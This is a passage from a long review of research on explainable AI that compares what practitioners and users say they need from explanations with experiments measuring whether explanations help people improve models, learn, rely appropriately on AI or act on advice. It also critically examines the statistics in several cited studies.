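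Another obstacle was that explanations often conflicted with experts' understanding of a problem, sometimes because the model had learned a misleading pattern, so organisations wanted an expert to check them first. Some explanations could also reveal private training data, and many organisations had no clear idea what they wanted an explanation for. One research scientist said that senior staff strongly promoted explainability, and at some organisations it became a formality.

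The disagreement with experts partly explains why engineers found these methods more useful than the public did. If an explanation shows that a smile detector is looking at the wrong part of the face, an engineer can repair the detector. A company has reason not to show customers that explanation until the detector is repaired.

Bhatt and colleagues considered only explanations of individual outputs, and their sample was not random. Members of a group devoted to good practice may well have been ahead of other companies, and if so, the gap was wider elsewhere. The finding is also from 2019, before the Court of Justice confirmed in 2025 that people have a right to an explanation of automated credit decisions. It is still good evidence that an organisation's plans to inform the public may be a poor guide to who sees its explanations.

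### Builders, breakers and consumers

Hong, Hullman and Bertini interviewed 22 people from 20 companies, in fields such as banking, health care and transport, to study how colleagues use explanations with one another. Seventeen were data scientists or machine learning engineers. The interviews suggested three roles: builders, who make a model; breakers, who look for its faults; and consumers, who use its results.

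These people described interpretability as a negotiation, not just a property of a model that one person can or can't understand. The negotiation begins when a team decides what to build and continues after the model is in use. Each person has some idea of how the model should behave, and they use explanations to compare those ideas.

Explanations are sometimes meant to build trust between the people involved. Suppose a bank's data scientist shows a risk manager how a new model treats missed payments. The manager may learn something about the model, but he also learns whether the data scientist understands lending. If she can explain why one missed payment matters less for a long-standing customer, he may be more willing to accept her next model too. Lipton found four meanings of trust in the literature, all about trust in the model.

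Hong and colleagues recruited people they knew in the industry, then asked them to suggest others. They looked for people who had dealt with interpretability problems or had to communicate a model's results. This is a sensible way to learn about such work, but it can't show how many teams manage without explanations. Their account of consumers comes mainly from the people who build models for those consumers.

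### What doctors and teachers would do with the information

In *Evaluating Actionability in Explainable AI*, Mansi, Kim and Riedl (2026) asked professionals who might use a model what they would do with each piece of information. They interviewed nine doctors and five computer science teachers for an average of 72 minutes each. The doctors imagined choosing a drug dose with the help of an AI system, and the teachers imagined placing students in courses. Each person saw a picture of a realistic screen and described how they would use it.

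From the interviews, the researchers compiled a catalogue of 12 kinds of information and 60 actions. These are some of the links they found:

| Information | Example | What people would do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Outside sources | Medical guidelines or average scores in the state | Compare them with the recommendation |
| Inputs to the model | A patient's age and glucose level | Think of other options |
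| Other users' experience | Why another doctor rejected the advice | Look for problems they had missed |
| Effects on others | What a drug costs the patient | Judge whether the treatment is affordable |
| Ways to get help | How soon somebody will correct an error | Report it, or contact somebody |

Participants most often mentioned outside sources, which do not explain the model. One doctor wanted to check the recommended dose against research she already trusted. But the picture included a search bar for such sources, which may have encouraged people to mention them.

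Several answers show that how useful a fact is depends on what else people know. One teacher saw that the model was 95% accurate and asked what would happen to the other 5% of students, and whether they would know how to correct the mistake. Another said she would lose faith in the system if she had to wait a semester for a correction, because she needed the recommendation now. A doctor with a medical question wanted an answer within 20 minutes.

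The 60 actions include 13 within the AI system, 17 outside it and 30 mental ones, such as understanding the model or setting expectations. Mansi and colleagues counted 2,190 instances of mental actions in the interviews, or 82% of the total, compared with 270 outside the system and 200 within it. When asked what they would do with information about the model's inputs, one doctor said they would trust the application more, but admitted that this was "not an active verb".

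Mansi and colleagues argue that mental actions matter because they guide what people do next. This is often true, since a doctor who thinks of another drug may prescribe it. But if every change of mind counts as an action, almost any information is "actionable". By Hullman's standard, an explanation that makes a doctor feel better about a dose she would have prescribed anyway has no value for that decision. The catalogue is best read as a list of ways information might help, because nobody in the study treated a patient or placed a student.

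The doctors and teachers interviewed did not distinguish between the model, its explanation and the rest of the screen, which makes their feedback hard to interpret. If a doctor complains that "the AI" doesn't suit her work, a developer may retrain the model when the problem is a missing button on the screen.

### Everyday software

In *Explanations in Everyday Software Systems*, Droste, Deters and colleagues (2024) surveyed 84 adults online in early 2023 about the three programs each had used most recently. They asked what had confused or frustrated people and what questions they had, and identified 315 needs for explanation in the answers.

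| What needed explaining | Needs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| How to use the software | 159 | 50.5% |
| How the software behaves | 95 | 30.2% |
| Terms and features specific to the program | 27 | 8.6% |
| Privacy and security | 23 | 7.3% |
| The design of the interface | 11 | 3.5% |

Only 15 of the needs, counted in the second row, were about algorithms and their outputs. Many more people wanted to know how to do something, such as sort emails into folders automatically.

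Most of the 252 programs in the survey answers were things like email, office and streaming software, which don't decide things like who gets a loan. It would therefore be wrong to conclude that people care little about how models make decisions. The needs also varied with the software. Privacy and security made up 16 of the 118 needs for communication and information software, but none of the 44 for programs such as office applications. The survey does show that explaining a model may not help somebody whose difficulty is with the program around it.

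### Where practice and the researchers' lists differ

Several needs found in these studies do not fit clearly under the main purposes in the earlier reviews. People wanted to adapt their own behaviour to a system, as with the clinic notes, and to learn about changes to it. They also wanted to build trust with colleagues, and to know who would correct an error and how soon. Some lists include learning how to operate a program, but researchers who explain models seldom focus on it.

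Suresh and colleagues left persuasion off their list, but designers at IBM said that product teams often worried about users trusting a system too little and wanted explanations to encourage adoption.

Contesting a decision is on the researchers' lists but barely appears in the interviews. The closest examples are a company that wanted to respond to customers' complaints and professionals who wanted to report errors. Getting a better decision next time is nearly absent too. Both are most likely rare because the researchers interviewed people who make decisions, such as loan officers, rather than the people those decisions affect.

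None of these studies recruited people because a model had helped decide something about them. Mansi and colleagues chose scenarios that affected patients and students, but interviewed only doctors and teachers. Some interviewees thought about the people affected, including the doctor who wanted to see drug prices. A patient might have asked whether he could refuse the recommendation, or whether the doctor had looked at his case herself.

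### Needs that people report but might not act on

Even the right people can give misleading answers. Droste and colleagues describe two biases. When an interviewer asks people whether they would like an explanation, they may say yes because it is the easy answer. They may also guess wrongly about what they would need if they have to imagine a system they have never used.

Both problems could have affected the hospital interviews. The participants had to imagine the system, and one prompt asked whether it should answer any other questions before they could trust it. The participant with 12 questions wanted a short summary of the model's methods. But an IBM designer doubted that busy doctors would stop work to read about an AI, and another said doctors cared most about not having their workflow interrupted. The participant and the designers could all be right, since a doctor may want a summary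 to be available but rarely open it.

Droste and colleagues tried to avoid these biases by asking about software people had really used, and about confusion in general rather than explanations. But they then had to decide which answers implied a need for explanation. For instance, they counted complaints that some functions were not obvious, though a clearer menu might solve that problem better than any explanation.

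Counting how often people use an explanation can hide how much it matters to a few of them. Suppose a bank asks 1,000 refused applicants whether they want an explanation, and 800 say yes. It sends one to all of them, 200 read it, and 10 find that it cites a missed payment that never happened. The 800 greatly overstates how many people will use the explanation, but the 10 have good reason to want it, and nobody could have picked them out in advance. To find them, the bank would have to follow the applicants after the refusal and record who corrected an error, appealed or applied again.

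## How people rate explanations when told what they are for

Interviews show what people want to know in their own work, but seldom whether the same person would prefer a different explanation for a different purpose. Researchers can test this by telling people what an explanation is for and then asking for ratings. Psychologists have done this with invented animals and machines, and AI researchers have used a list of qualities an explanation might have.

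### Explanations people can use again

The psychologists Tania Lombrozo and Frank Keil have described many reasons people seek explanations, including to predict events, diagnose faults, assign blame and justify their own actions. In 2006, Lombrozo and Susan Carey proposed that explanations help with later reasoning because they highlight relationships that also hold in other cases. *Explanation Is Effective Because It Is Selective* (Lombrozo and Liquin, 2023) reviews evidence that people are more curious about a "why" question when they expect to learn something useful from the answer. Tim Miller's review adds that a good explanation should fit what people already know.

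If Lombrozo and Carey are right, people should rate an explanation higher when it suits their next task. Vasilyeva, Wilkenfeld and Lombrozo (2017) tested this in three experiments in *Contextual utility affects the perceived quality of explanations*. In the first, 412 people read about 16 invented organisms and objects. One was the glenta, a microorganism whose light sensors make it rise to the ocean's surface during the day, where it replenishes its oxygen. Participants then rated an explanation of why it rises, from 1 (very bad) to 9 (very good). The explanation cited a cause (the light sensors), a function (getting oxygen) or the organism's kind (it is a glenta, and glentas rise), or it was circular (some things can rise).

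Most participants knew they would next have to predict whether a hidden organism also rises. Some would learn only whether it had the same sensors, others only whether it needed oxygen, and others only whether it was a glenta. Everyone read the same facts, so only the expected task differed.

The second experiment gave 496 people the role of a museum assistant who had to group the exhibits, work out what caused their features or work out what the features were for. In the third, with 246 people, some played a guessing game and learned from the feedback that either causes or functions were the better clue. The average ratings were:

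| Experiment | Participants' task or what they had learned | Explanation by cause | Explanation by function |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Predict from causes | 7.44 | 6.57 |
| 1 | Predict from functions | 6.64 | 7.49 |
| 2 | Find what causes a feature | 7.29 | 6.90 |
| 2 | Find what a feature is for | 6.19 | 7.52 |
| 3 | Causes are the better clue | 7.97 | 5.95 |
| 3 | Functions are the better clue | 6.78 | 6.13 |

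In the first two experiments, the task reversed which of the two explanations people rated higher. The second experiment also spelled out the alternative in the question, asking for example why a refrigerator lowers its temperature "as opposed to not lowering" it, so people's goals mattered even when the question was exactly the same. In the third experiment, people preferred the explanation by cause whichever task they had, and the task changed only how strongly they preferred it.

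Other people in the third experiment played a shopping game that drew attention to causes or functions without making them useful, and this had no detectable effect on their ratings. But the difference between the effects of the two games was not quite significant (p = 0.098), so attention might still account for part of the result.

Vasilyeva and colleagues call these effects "small but reliable". A person's purpose could change which of two good explanations they preferred, but it couldn't make them prefer a poor one. In the first experiment, an explanation by cause scored 7.07 on average and a circular one 1.88, a far larger gap than any task produced. People who expected to predict from an organism's kind rated the explanation by kind higher than other participants did, at 4.03, but they still rated the explanation by cause at 7.46.

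The first two experiments also appear in an earlier conference paper, *Goals Affect the Perceived Quality of Explanations*, so the two papers largely present the same evidence. Neither paper reports how well people made the predictions, so the explanations they preferred may not have helped them predict.

*A Communication-First Account of Explanation* (2025) points out that philosophers of explanation have been reluctant to build practical factors like these into their theories. Vasilyeva and colleagues accept that their results could fit a more traditional view, in which the complete explanation stays the same and the task determines which part of it people want to hear. Which view is right hardly matters to a bank with room for two sentences in a refusal letter, since it has to choose a part anyway.

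### Twelve qualities and six purposes

Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Connecting Algorithmic Research and Usage Contexts*, asked people what an explanation of an AI system should be like for a given purpose. They based their six purposes, which they call usage contexts, mainly on the earlier interviews with IBM designers:

- **Model improvement:** a developer wants to fix or improve the model.
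- **Capability assessment:** a new user wants to know what the system can and can't do.
- **Decision support:** a user is deciding what to do about a recommendation.
- **Adapting control:** a user wants to adjust the system or how it uses her data.
- **Domain learning:** somebody wants to learn about the subject, such as investing.
- **Model auditing:** somebody checks whether the model complies with the law or other requirements.

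They took 12 qualities from the research literature. The next table paraphrases their definitions and gives each quality's average importance rating across all purposes and participants, from 1 (not important) to 5 (very important).

| Quality | The explanation... | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | is true to how the AI reaches its recommendations | 4.31 |
| Translucence | is open about its own limits, such as when it holds | 4.27 |
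| Uncertainty | reflects how sure the AI is | 4.20 |
| Stability | stays consistent for similar cases | 4.05 |
| Interactivity | can answer follow-up questions | 3.97 |
| Comprehensibility | is easy to understand | 3.96 |
| Completeness | covers everything the AI uses, or applies to many of its recommendations | 3.78 |
| Actionability | helps the person decide what to do next | 3.72 |
| Personalization | suits the person's needs and preferences | 3.54 |
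| Coherence | agrees with what the person already knows about the subject | 3.46 |
| Compactness | gives only necessary information | 3.22 |
| Novelty | gives new or surprising information | 2.93 |

The participants were 35 experts on explainable AI and 32 crowd workers. Liao and colleagues invited 25 researchers who had published on the subject and asked them to pass the invitation on. Each expert considered one of five systems, which helped with investments, loan applications, hiring, medical diagnosis or predicting whether a defendant would reoffend. All the crowd workers considered the investment system. Liao and colleagues looked for workers who owned financial assets, taught them the 12 definitions with examples from a film recommender, and left out five people who finished in under ten minutes.

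### What changed with the purpose

The table below combines the two groups' ratings for the six qualities that were rated highest for at least one purpose or showed a clear contrast. It leaves out model improvement, which only experts rated. Bold marks the highest rating for each purpose.

| Quality | Capability assessment | Decision support | Adapting control | Domain learning | Auditing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
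| Faithfulness | 4.10 | 4.22 | 4.31 | 4.24 | **4.66** |
| Translucence | **4.24** | 4.24 | **4.36** | 4.16 | 4.36 |
| Uncertainty | **4.24** | **4.31** | 4.34 | 4.03 | 4.06 |
| Comprehensibility | **4.24** | 4.07 | 3.72 | 4.19 | 3.60 |
| Stability | 4.06 | 3.88 | 4.09 | **4.27** | 3.97 |
| Completeness | 3.45 | 3.34 | 3.76 | 4.04 | 4.28 |

Four of these numbers differ from the published ones, which seem to contain errors. For adapting control, the paper gives translucence a combined rating of 4.46, which is higher than both the experts' average (4.29) and the workers' (4.44). For domain learning, its combined column has 11 numbers for 12 qualities, so most of them are next to the wrong quality. The table uses the weighted average of the two groups for translucence under adapting control, and for translucence, uncertainty and completeness under domain learning.

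The ratings for completeness differ most clearly, at 4.28 for auditing and 3.34 for decision support. This makes sense, because an auditor who sees only some of a model's inputs might miss one that is illegal to use, while a loan officer deciding on one application doesn't need a full account of the model. One expert made a similar point about decision support, adding that knowing how certain a prediction is would help them treat it with caution.

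Comprehensibility mattered most for capability assessment and least for auditing. New users may give up on a system they can't understand quickly, while an auditor can spend a day on a difficult report. Ratings for personalization varied even more than those for completeness, from 3.94 for capability assessment to 2.87 for auditing.

For model improvement, the experts rated faithfulness (4.61) and stability (4.27) highest. They rated interactivity only 3.33, and one explained that a developer should have the skills to find the cause of a problem without it.

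The order of the highest ratings in a column is often uncertain, and only auditing had a clear winner. For decision support, the ratings of uncertainty, translucence and faithfulness are within 0.09 of each other, so replacing a few participants could easily have changed their order.

### What stayed the same

Faithfulness ranked first overall in both groups, though its lead over the next quality was not statistically significant in either. It never fell below 4.10 for any purpose. Novelty ranked last overall and averaged only 3.12 even for domain learning. Participants may have reasoned that a surprising explanation is often wrong. However, the pneumonia researchers learned something from the asthma rule because it contradicted what doctors knew, which would have earned it a low rating for coherence and a high one for novelty.

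The experts' ratings provide the direct test of whether purpose changed the importance of the qualities. The p-value was 0.038, which is fairly weak evidence. Readers cannot check it from the printed figures, because the F value used to calculate it, printed as 3.351, is probably a copying error. The paper gives the same F value for a different test, and with the stated sample it would imply a p-value far below 0.038.

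The type of system had no significant effect on the experts' ratings (p = 0.371). But with only about seven experts per system, Liao and colleagues could easily have missed a real difference between medicine and lending. Their finding is therefore weak evidence that ratings from investors also apply to patients.

Experts and workers broadly agreed about which qualities mattered for which purpose. But for adapting control, workers rated personalization 4.09 and experts rated it 2.94. For decision support, experts ranked interactivity first and workers ranked it seventh. Liao and colleagues suggest that users may want a system to give them a suitable explanation straight away, without having to question it. Another possible reason is that the experts had read many papers recommending interactive explanations.

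### How the wording may have led people

Some qualities are defined in ways that make them hard to call unimportant. Few people, for example, will say they don't need an explanation to be "truthful". Participants could also rate all 12 qualities as very important, even though some conflict in practice. For example, a complete explanation of a random forest is unlikely to be compact.

In the capability assessment task, investors read that they wanted explanations to understand the system's "risks and limitations". They then rated how important it was for the explanation to be transparent about "its limitations". In this definition of translucence, "its" refers to the explanation, but a hurried worker could easily think it meant the AI. If so, part of the high rating for translucence only reflects the goal stated in the task.

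A similar problem arose in *A Sim2Real Approach for Identifying Task-Relevant Properties in Interpretable Machine Learning* (2024). People received information about the health of imaginary aliens and rated whether it narrowed down the measurements they had to look at. The researchers meant to ask whether the information used few inputs, but they suspect that people took the question to be about general usefulness.

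*Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities* (2025) found that many users seem to form one overall impression of a counterfactual explanation instead of judging its fairness, consistency and completeness separately. Their satisfaction depended mostly on whether they could carry out the suggested change and believed it would work. Completeness mattered less.

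This result usefully adds to the 2022 survey, because Liao and colleagues deliberately left out contesting a decision, and none of the purposes they included covers getting a better decision next time. Actionability ranked eighth of 12 in their survey, but a refused loan applicant might well rank it first.

### Choosing an explanation from the ratings

Liao and colleagues suggest using their ratings as weights. A researcher would score a method on each quality, multiply each score by that quality's importance rating for the purpose, and add up the results. An invented example with four of the qualities shows how much the purpose would matter. Suppose that showing similar past cases scores 0.8 on uncertainty and comprehensibility and 0.4 on stability and completeness, while a long list of rules scores 0.4 on the first two and 0.8 on the last two.

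| Purpose | Past cases | List of rules | List of rules, if its two 0.8 scores were 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision support | 9.59 | 9.13 | 9.85 |
| Auditing | 9.43 | 9.66 | 10.49 |

The method that ranks first depends on the purpose, but the margins are small, and a slight improvement to the list of rules makes it rank first for both purposes. The weights are so similar that purpose matters only when two methods are otherwise almost equal, much as it did with the glentas. The rating scale may be partly responsible for this similarity, since the weights might have varied much more if people had been made to give up one quality to get another.

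The same problem affects the claim by Liao and colleagues that users will accept less faithfulness when they are getting to know a system. People still rated faithfulness as important in that situation, at 4.10, and nobody asked them how much of it they would give up for an easier explanation. According to *Towards a Unified Framework for Evaluating Explanations* (2024), some researchers warn that unfaithful explanations mislead people, while others think an approximation can be good enough for a particular user and task.

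Even someone who wants only faithfulness may not know which explanation to choose. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) proves that three common measures of it can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. Two of these measures are sufficiency and comprehensiveness. Suppose a bank approves anyone who has both a steady job and a high income, or both savings and a guarantor, and an applicant has all four. The explanation "steady job and high income" does well on sufficiency, because those two facts alone would get her the loan, but badly on comprehensiveness, because the bank would still approve her without them. "Steady job and savings" does badly on sufficiency, because those two facts alone would not get her the loan, but well on comprehensiveness, because the bank would refuse her without them.

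Most participants in the 2022 survey were also imagining a purpose they didn't actually have. They rated uncertainty near the top, whereas the IBM designers had ranked questions about a system's performance near the bottom. An investor may want to know how sure the system is without knowing how to use an answer like "62% confident".

Letting people see the explanation before they rate it would not fully solve this problem. *What Does Evaluation of Explainable Artificial Intelligence Actually Tell Us?* (2024) warns that an explanation can persuade people that they understand a model when they don't. They would then rate it highly for a purpose it fails to serve, and only their performance on the task could reveal the mistake.

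## Experiments that measure whether an explanation did its job

Researchers can give people different explanations and measure what they achieve with them, instead of asking for ratings. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley, 2026) defines a separate measure for each of five purposes and bases each one on an earlier experiment with people.

### One formula for five purposes

Four of the five measures have the same general form, and the one for recourse adds a second factor:

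M(e) = E[φ(X⁺)]

Here e is the explanation and X is whatever the explanation should change, such as the model or the person. X⁺ is X after somebody has used the explanation, φ is a score for how good the result is, and E is the average over the people and AI systems of interest.

Suppose a bank gives three developers a list of the inputs its model relies on most, and each uses it to repair the model. If the repaired models are 84%, 86% and 91% accurate, M(e) is the average, 87%. This doesn't show whether the list helped, because developers without it might have reached 88%. Kenny and colleagues therefore use M to rank several explanations, along with the option of giving none.

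| Purpose | What researchers score | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Model improvement | The model, after somebody has changed it | Its accuracy or fairness |
| Knowledge extraction | The person, working alone after learning from the AI | A medical student's diagnoses |
| Reliance calibration | The person and the AI, working together | The accuracy of their joint decisions |
| Actionable recommendation | Whether the person follows the advice, times the benefit if she does | The value of a loan she later gets |
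| System engagement | How much the person uses the system | How often viewers watch a recommended film |

The measure for actionable recommendation, which covers recourse, multiplies each person's chance of following the advice by their benefit from following it, then averages the results. Suppose half of a bank's refused applicants always follow its advice and gain €200 each. The others never follow it but would have gained €1,000 each. The average gain is €100. Multiplying the average rate of following (50%) by the average benefit (€600) would give €300, which is too high because the people who would gain more never follow the advice.

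Researchers still have to choose φ, and a poor choice can give a useful explanation a low score. For example, if φ were accuracy on the old hospital records, an explanation that exposed the asthma rule would score badly. The list of purposes is also incomplete, as Kenny and colleagues acknowledge. It omits contesting a decision, for example, although the Court of Justice based the right to an explanation mainly on that purpose.

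### Healthcare workers repair a diabetes model

In *EXMOS*, Bhattacharya, Stumpf and colleagues (2024) gave 70 healthcare workers 15 minutes to improve a model that predicts diabetes. The model, a random forest trained on the records of Pima women, was 80% accurate on test cases. The records had obvious faults, such as far too many zeros. Participants could drop an input, exclude patients with extreme values, or choose faults for the program to correct. After each change, the program retrained the model and showed its new accuracy.

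Each participant saw one of three dashboards. The data-centred one described the training records, including unusual values and an overall quality score. The model-centred one showed SHAP importance scores and simple rules that approximated the model. The combined dashboard contained everything from both.

| Dashboard | Participants | Share who improved the model |
|---|---|---|
| Combined | 18 | 88.8% |
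| Data-centred | 25 | 59.25% |
| Model-centred | 27 | 40% |

The combined group ended with significantly more accurate models than either other group. The data-centred and model-centred groups did not differ significantly (p = 0.102), and the figures reported for them contain a mistake. No whole number of people out of 25 gives 59.25%, but 16 out of 27 does, and 40% is exactly 10 out of 25. The paper probably swapped either the two percentages or the two group sizes.

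Interviews with 30 other healthcare workers suggest why model-centred explanations weren't enough. Sixteen found these explanations insufficient on their own or couldn't act on them. They already had views about which factors matter in diabetes and trusted those views more than the computed scores. Learning that the model relies heavily on glucose also gives a nurse nothing to fix, while finding a column full of zeros shows them where to start.

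The combined group found the task more demanding and spent longer looking at the dashboard, but did not trust the system more or understand it measurably better. A study measuring only trust and understanding would have missed the benefit.

The size of the benefit is also doubtful. Bhattacharya and colleagues recruited 92 people and excluded 22 who didn't finish the tasks or the survey. If they assigned about 31 people to each dashboard, the combined dashboard's group lost about 13, and the others lost about 6 and 4. People who struggled with the crowded combined dashboard may have given up, leaving a more capable group. Participants also kept whichever settings gave the best accuracy on the test cases, so some improvements may have been luck. Everyone received explanations, so the experiment can't show whether any dashboard was better than none.

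### Learning about the drink-drive limit

In *Features of Explainability*, Warren, Keane and Byrne (2022) had 127 people predict whether an app would classify somebody as having drunk too much to drive. The app applied a standard formula to five facts: how much alcohol the person drank, over how long, their weight, their gender and whether they had a full stomach.

Participants first judged 40 practice cases and saw the correct answer after each one. One group also read a counterfactual explanation, such as that John would have been under the limit if he had drunk 3 units instead of 5. Another group read a causal explanation, such as that John was over the limit because he drank 5 units. The control group read only that John was over the limit. Everyone then judged 40 new cases without feedback, and rated their satisfaction and trust.

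| Group | Correct answers | Satisfaction | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | 63.6% | 27.8 | 26.2 |
| Causal | 61.4% | 22.8 | 20.2 |
| Control | 59.0% | 25.9 | 23.1 |

The counterfactual group was significantly more accurate than the control group, but the causal group did not differ significantly from either. The counterfactual group's gain was small, at fewer than four extra correct answers out of 80. Guessing would give 50%, since half the cases were over the limit.

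Kenny and colleagues treat these percentages as accuracy after training, but they are averages over both the practice cases and the later test. If counterfactuals had taught people more, their lead should probably have grown by the test, but Warren and colleagues found no sign that it did. Whichever explanation they had seen, people improved between practice and test on questions about gender and a full stomach, which have only two possible values, but not on questions about units, weight or time.

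The ratings followed a different order. Participants rated causal explanations lowest for both satisfaction and trust, significantly below counterfactual ones. Someone choosing by these ratings would give no explanation rather than a causal one, even though people who read causal explanations were at least as accurate as the control group.

### Knowing when to overrule a model

Appropriate reliance means following a model when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong. Suppose a person makes 16 yes-or-no decisions with advice from a model that is right about 10 of them:

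| Explanation | Correct advice she follows | Wrong advice she follows | Her correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 of 10 | 3 of 6 | 11 |
| One that makes every answer sound convincing | 10 of 10 | 6 of 6 | 10 |
| One that reveals some of the model's mistakes | 9 of 10 | 2 of 6 | 13 |

The convincing explanation makes her agree with the model more often and make worse decisions. This is overreliance, and asking her how much she trusts the model wouldn't reveal it.

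In *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023), Valerie Chen, Q. Vera Liao and colleagues had participants think aloud while working on two prediction tasks. Kenny and colleagues identify these tasks as judging people's income from census data and their profession from a short biography. Feature-based explanations did not improve decisions and made people rely more on the model when it was wrong. Example-based explanations led to better decisions than feature-based ones, and helped people and the model do better together than either could alone.

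Chen, Liao and colleagues trace these results to people's intuitions about the right answer, the features that matter and the limits of AI. A feature attribution can easily mislead people's intuitions about which features matter. For example, it sounds reasonable for a model to predict a high income from someone's education, but the prediction may still be wrong.

Similar cases can give people a better warning that the model may be wrong. In Kenny and colleagues' reconstruction of this experiment, each example came with its true answer and the model's prediction, so people could see whether the model had been wrong about somebody similar. They couldn't have worked this out from the case in front of them, so the proof that an ideal reasoner gains nothing from an explanation doesn't apply here.

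The ranking of the explanations also changed between the two tasks. Examples gave the highest average accuracy in both, but accuracy with feature attributions was lower than unaided accuracy for income and higher for biographies. Some of these differences may not be statistically significant, but they are a reason not to expect the same ranking for every task that involves relying on a model.

*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two working alone, and adding an explanation made no significant difference. That average could include some explanations that help and others that do harm, as the two kinds in Chen and Liao's experiment suggest.

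### Acting on advice and choosing a film

For recourse, Kenny and colleagues use a 2024 study by Tominaga, Yamashita and Kurashima. Japanese participants imagined that a lender had refused them a loan and rated several plans for getting accepted. Kenny and colleagues report that participants were moderately less willing to carry out plans that required bigger changes.

The study measured only what people said they would do, so it covers the "follows" factor in the recourse formula but not "benefit". Even its measure of "follows" is uncertain, since someone who says she would pay off €3,000 may not manage it. To measure both, researchers would have to track real applicants until they applied again.

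Participants' comments suggest that a counterfactual asking for only a small change may be good advice but a poor justification. Two people who thought their plan differed little from their current situation rated the acceptability of the refusal 1 and 2 out of 7, while a third, who needed a very different career, rated it 7. Other people were willing to act because the change looked easy. This evidence is only suggestive because it comes from 13 quotations, not a comparison across all participants.

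The experiment on engagement is much older, dating from 2000. Herlocker, Konstan and Riedl showed people a film recommendation with one of 21 explanations and asked them to rate how likely they were to see the film, from 1 to 7. Kenny and colleagues report that explanations based on viewers with similar tastes did best, those based on features such as actors or awards did slightly worse, and statistical ones did worst. Among the six versions they could reconstruct, average ratings ranged from 3.94 to 5.25. The lowest was below the rating for a recommendation with no explanation, so a bad explanation can make people less interested in the film.

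An explanation can score well on this measure by persuading people to choose a film, even if they don't enjoy it. To find out whether the explanation helped them choose well, researchers would have to ask them again after they watched the film.

### What automatic measures leave out

Because these experiments need participants, time and a suitable task, many researchers instead use a proxy measure, usually one that a computer can calculate. For counterfactual explanations, a common proxy is the number of inputs that have to change. The refused loan applicant's two counterfactuals, a lower debt ratio and a higher income, each change one input, so this measure gives them the same score, even if she has enough savings to reduce her debt but no prospect of a better job.

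Some proxies are more informative. In the Japanese study, the size of the change predicted willingness to act, though only moderately. Such evidence is often lacking. Warren and colleagues cite a review of 117 papers on counterfactual explanations, which found that only 21% included any user test and about 7% tested the specific properties claimed for a method.

In *Unifying VXAI*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025) found 362 publications that introduce or use automatic measures of explanations, and sorted the measures into 41 groups. They assign the measures to seven qualities, including brevity, faithfulness and how quickly a computer can produce the explanation. The seven do not include how well a person performs a task. They deliberately left out studies with people, so their count can't show what share of researchers rely on proxies alone.

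Lago, Zamzmi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Explainability*, do include usefulness. The four researchers work at the US Food and Drug Administration and propose that developers of medical AI assess explanations on four criteria:

- **Consistency:** small changes to an image don't change the explanation much.
- **Plausibility:** the explanation points to what an expert would expect.
- **Fidelity:** the explanation matches the model's internal workings.
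- **Usefulness:** people do their task better with it.

A demonstration of the framework used 150 artificial mammograms, half of them containing a lesion. Two methods produced heatmaps of the areas that influenced a lesion detector. Ablation CAM, which removes parts of the model to see how the output changes, produced heatmaps that matched the lesions' true positions better than those from Eigen CAM, which summarises the main patterns in the model's internal activity. But the demonstration covers only the first three criteria. It doesn't show whether a radiologist would find more cancers with either heatmap.

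Usefulness can also depend on presentation. In an experiment that Lago and colleagues describe, people took 140% longer when given diagrams showing how combinations of image regions led to a classification. When the researchers added interactive highlighting, response times fell by 30% and accuracy rose by 30%. An automatic measure of how faithfully the underlying diagrams represent the model would have given little reason to expect the improvement.

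The best argument for automatic measures is that people are poor judges of faithfulness. As Dembinsky and colleagues point out, someone who sees a heatmap highlight the wrong part of a picture can't tell whether the model used that part or the explanation method failed. A reasonable-looking heatmap may also come from a faulty method applied to a faulty model. Automatic measures can help with this problem, which a user study alone can't solve. Researchers who want to claim that an explanation is both true and useful therefore need both automatic measures and user studies.

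Simplified tasks with real participants are another kind of proxy, which Doshi-Velez and Kim suggested as a cheaper test. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues compared one with a real task in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI Systems* (2020). Some participants predicted an AI's decision from its explanation, while others made the decision themselves with the AI's help. Neither the results of the prediction task nor participants' trust and preferences predicted how well people did on the real task.

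### Language models as stand-in participants

Kenny and colleagues tested whether language models could replace people in early evaluations. They adapted the five human studies for 14 models and checked whether each model ranked the explanations in the same order as people had, even if its scores differed from theirs.

They compare this to two inaccurate thermometers, which can still agree on which day was hotter. The ranking of two explanations stays the same if the errors for them differ by less than the true gap between them. Suppose a language model in the drink-drive experiment is 15 points more accurate than people with both counterfactual and causal explanations. It will then rank the two as people did. But people scored only 2.2 points higher with counterfactual explanations than with causal ones, so if the model is 15 points more accurate than people with counterfactual explanations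 and 18 points more accurate with causal ones, the order reverses.

Agreement was measured with a correlation that is 1 when two rankings are identical, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when they are opposite.

| Purpose | Average correlation | Models that matched the human order exactly | Models with a negative correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| System engagement | 0.76 | 0 of 14 | 0 of 14 |
| Knowledge extraction | 0.71 | 8 of 14 | 1 of 14 |
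| Reliance calibration | 0.67 | 4 of 14 | 0 of 14 |
| Model improvement | 0.57 | 6 of 14 | 2 of 14 |
| Actionable recommendation | 0.51 | Not applicable | 0 of 14 |

The average over all five was 0.65. GPT-5 mini did best at 0.88, and Gemma 3 27B did worst at 0.31. The row for actionable recommendation differs from the others because Kenny and colleagues checked whether each model was less willing to carry out plans that required bigger changes, not whether it ranked the plans as people had.

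These correlations are weaker evidence than they seem. Three of the studies compared only three conditions, which can be ranked in six ways. A random ranking has a one in six chance of matching the human ranking exactly and an even chance of correlating positively with it. A ranking that swaps two neighbouring conditions still has a correlation of 0.5.

Parts of the human rankings are also uncertain, so some of the models' apparent mistakes may not be mistakes. Kenny and colleagues use "combined, data-centred, model-centred" as the correct order for the diabetes experiment, although the last two groups did not differ significantly. They also count it as an error if a model places causal explanations above counterfactual ones, although that difference was not significant in people either. Across 26 pairs of conditions, the models tended to agree with people more often when the human difference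 was larger.

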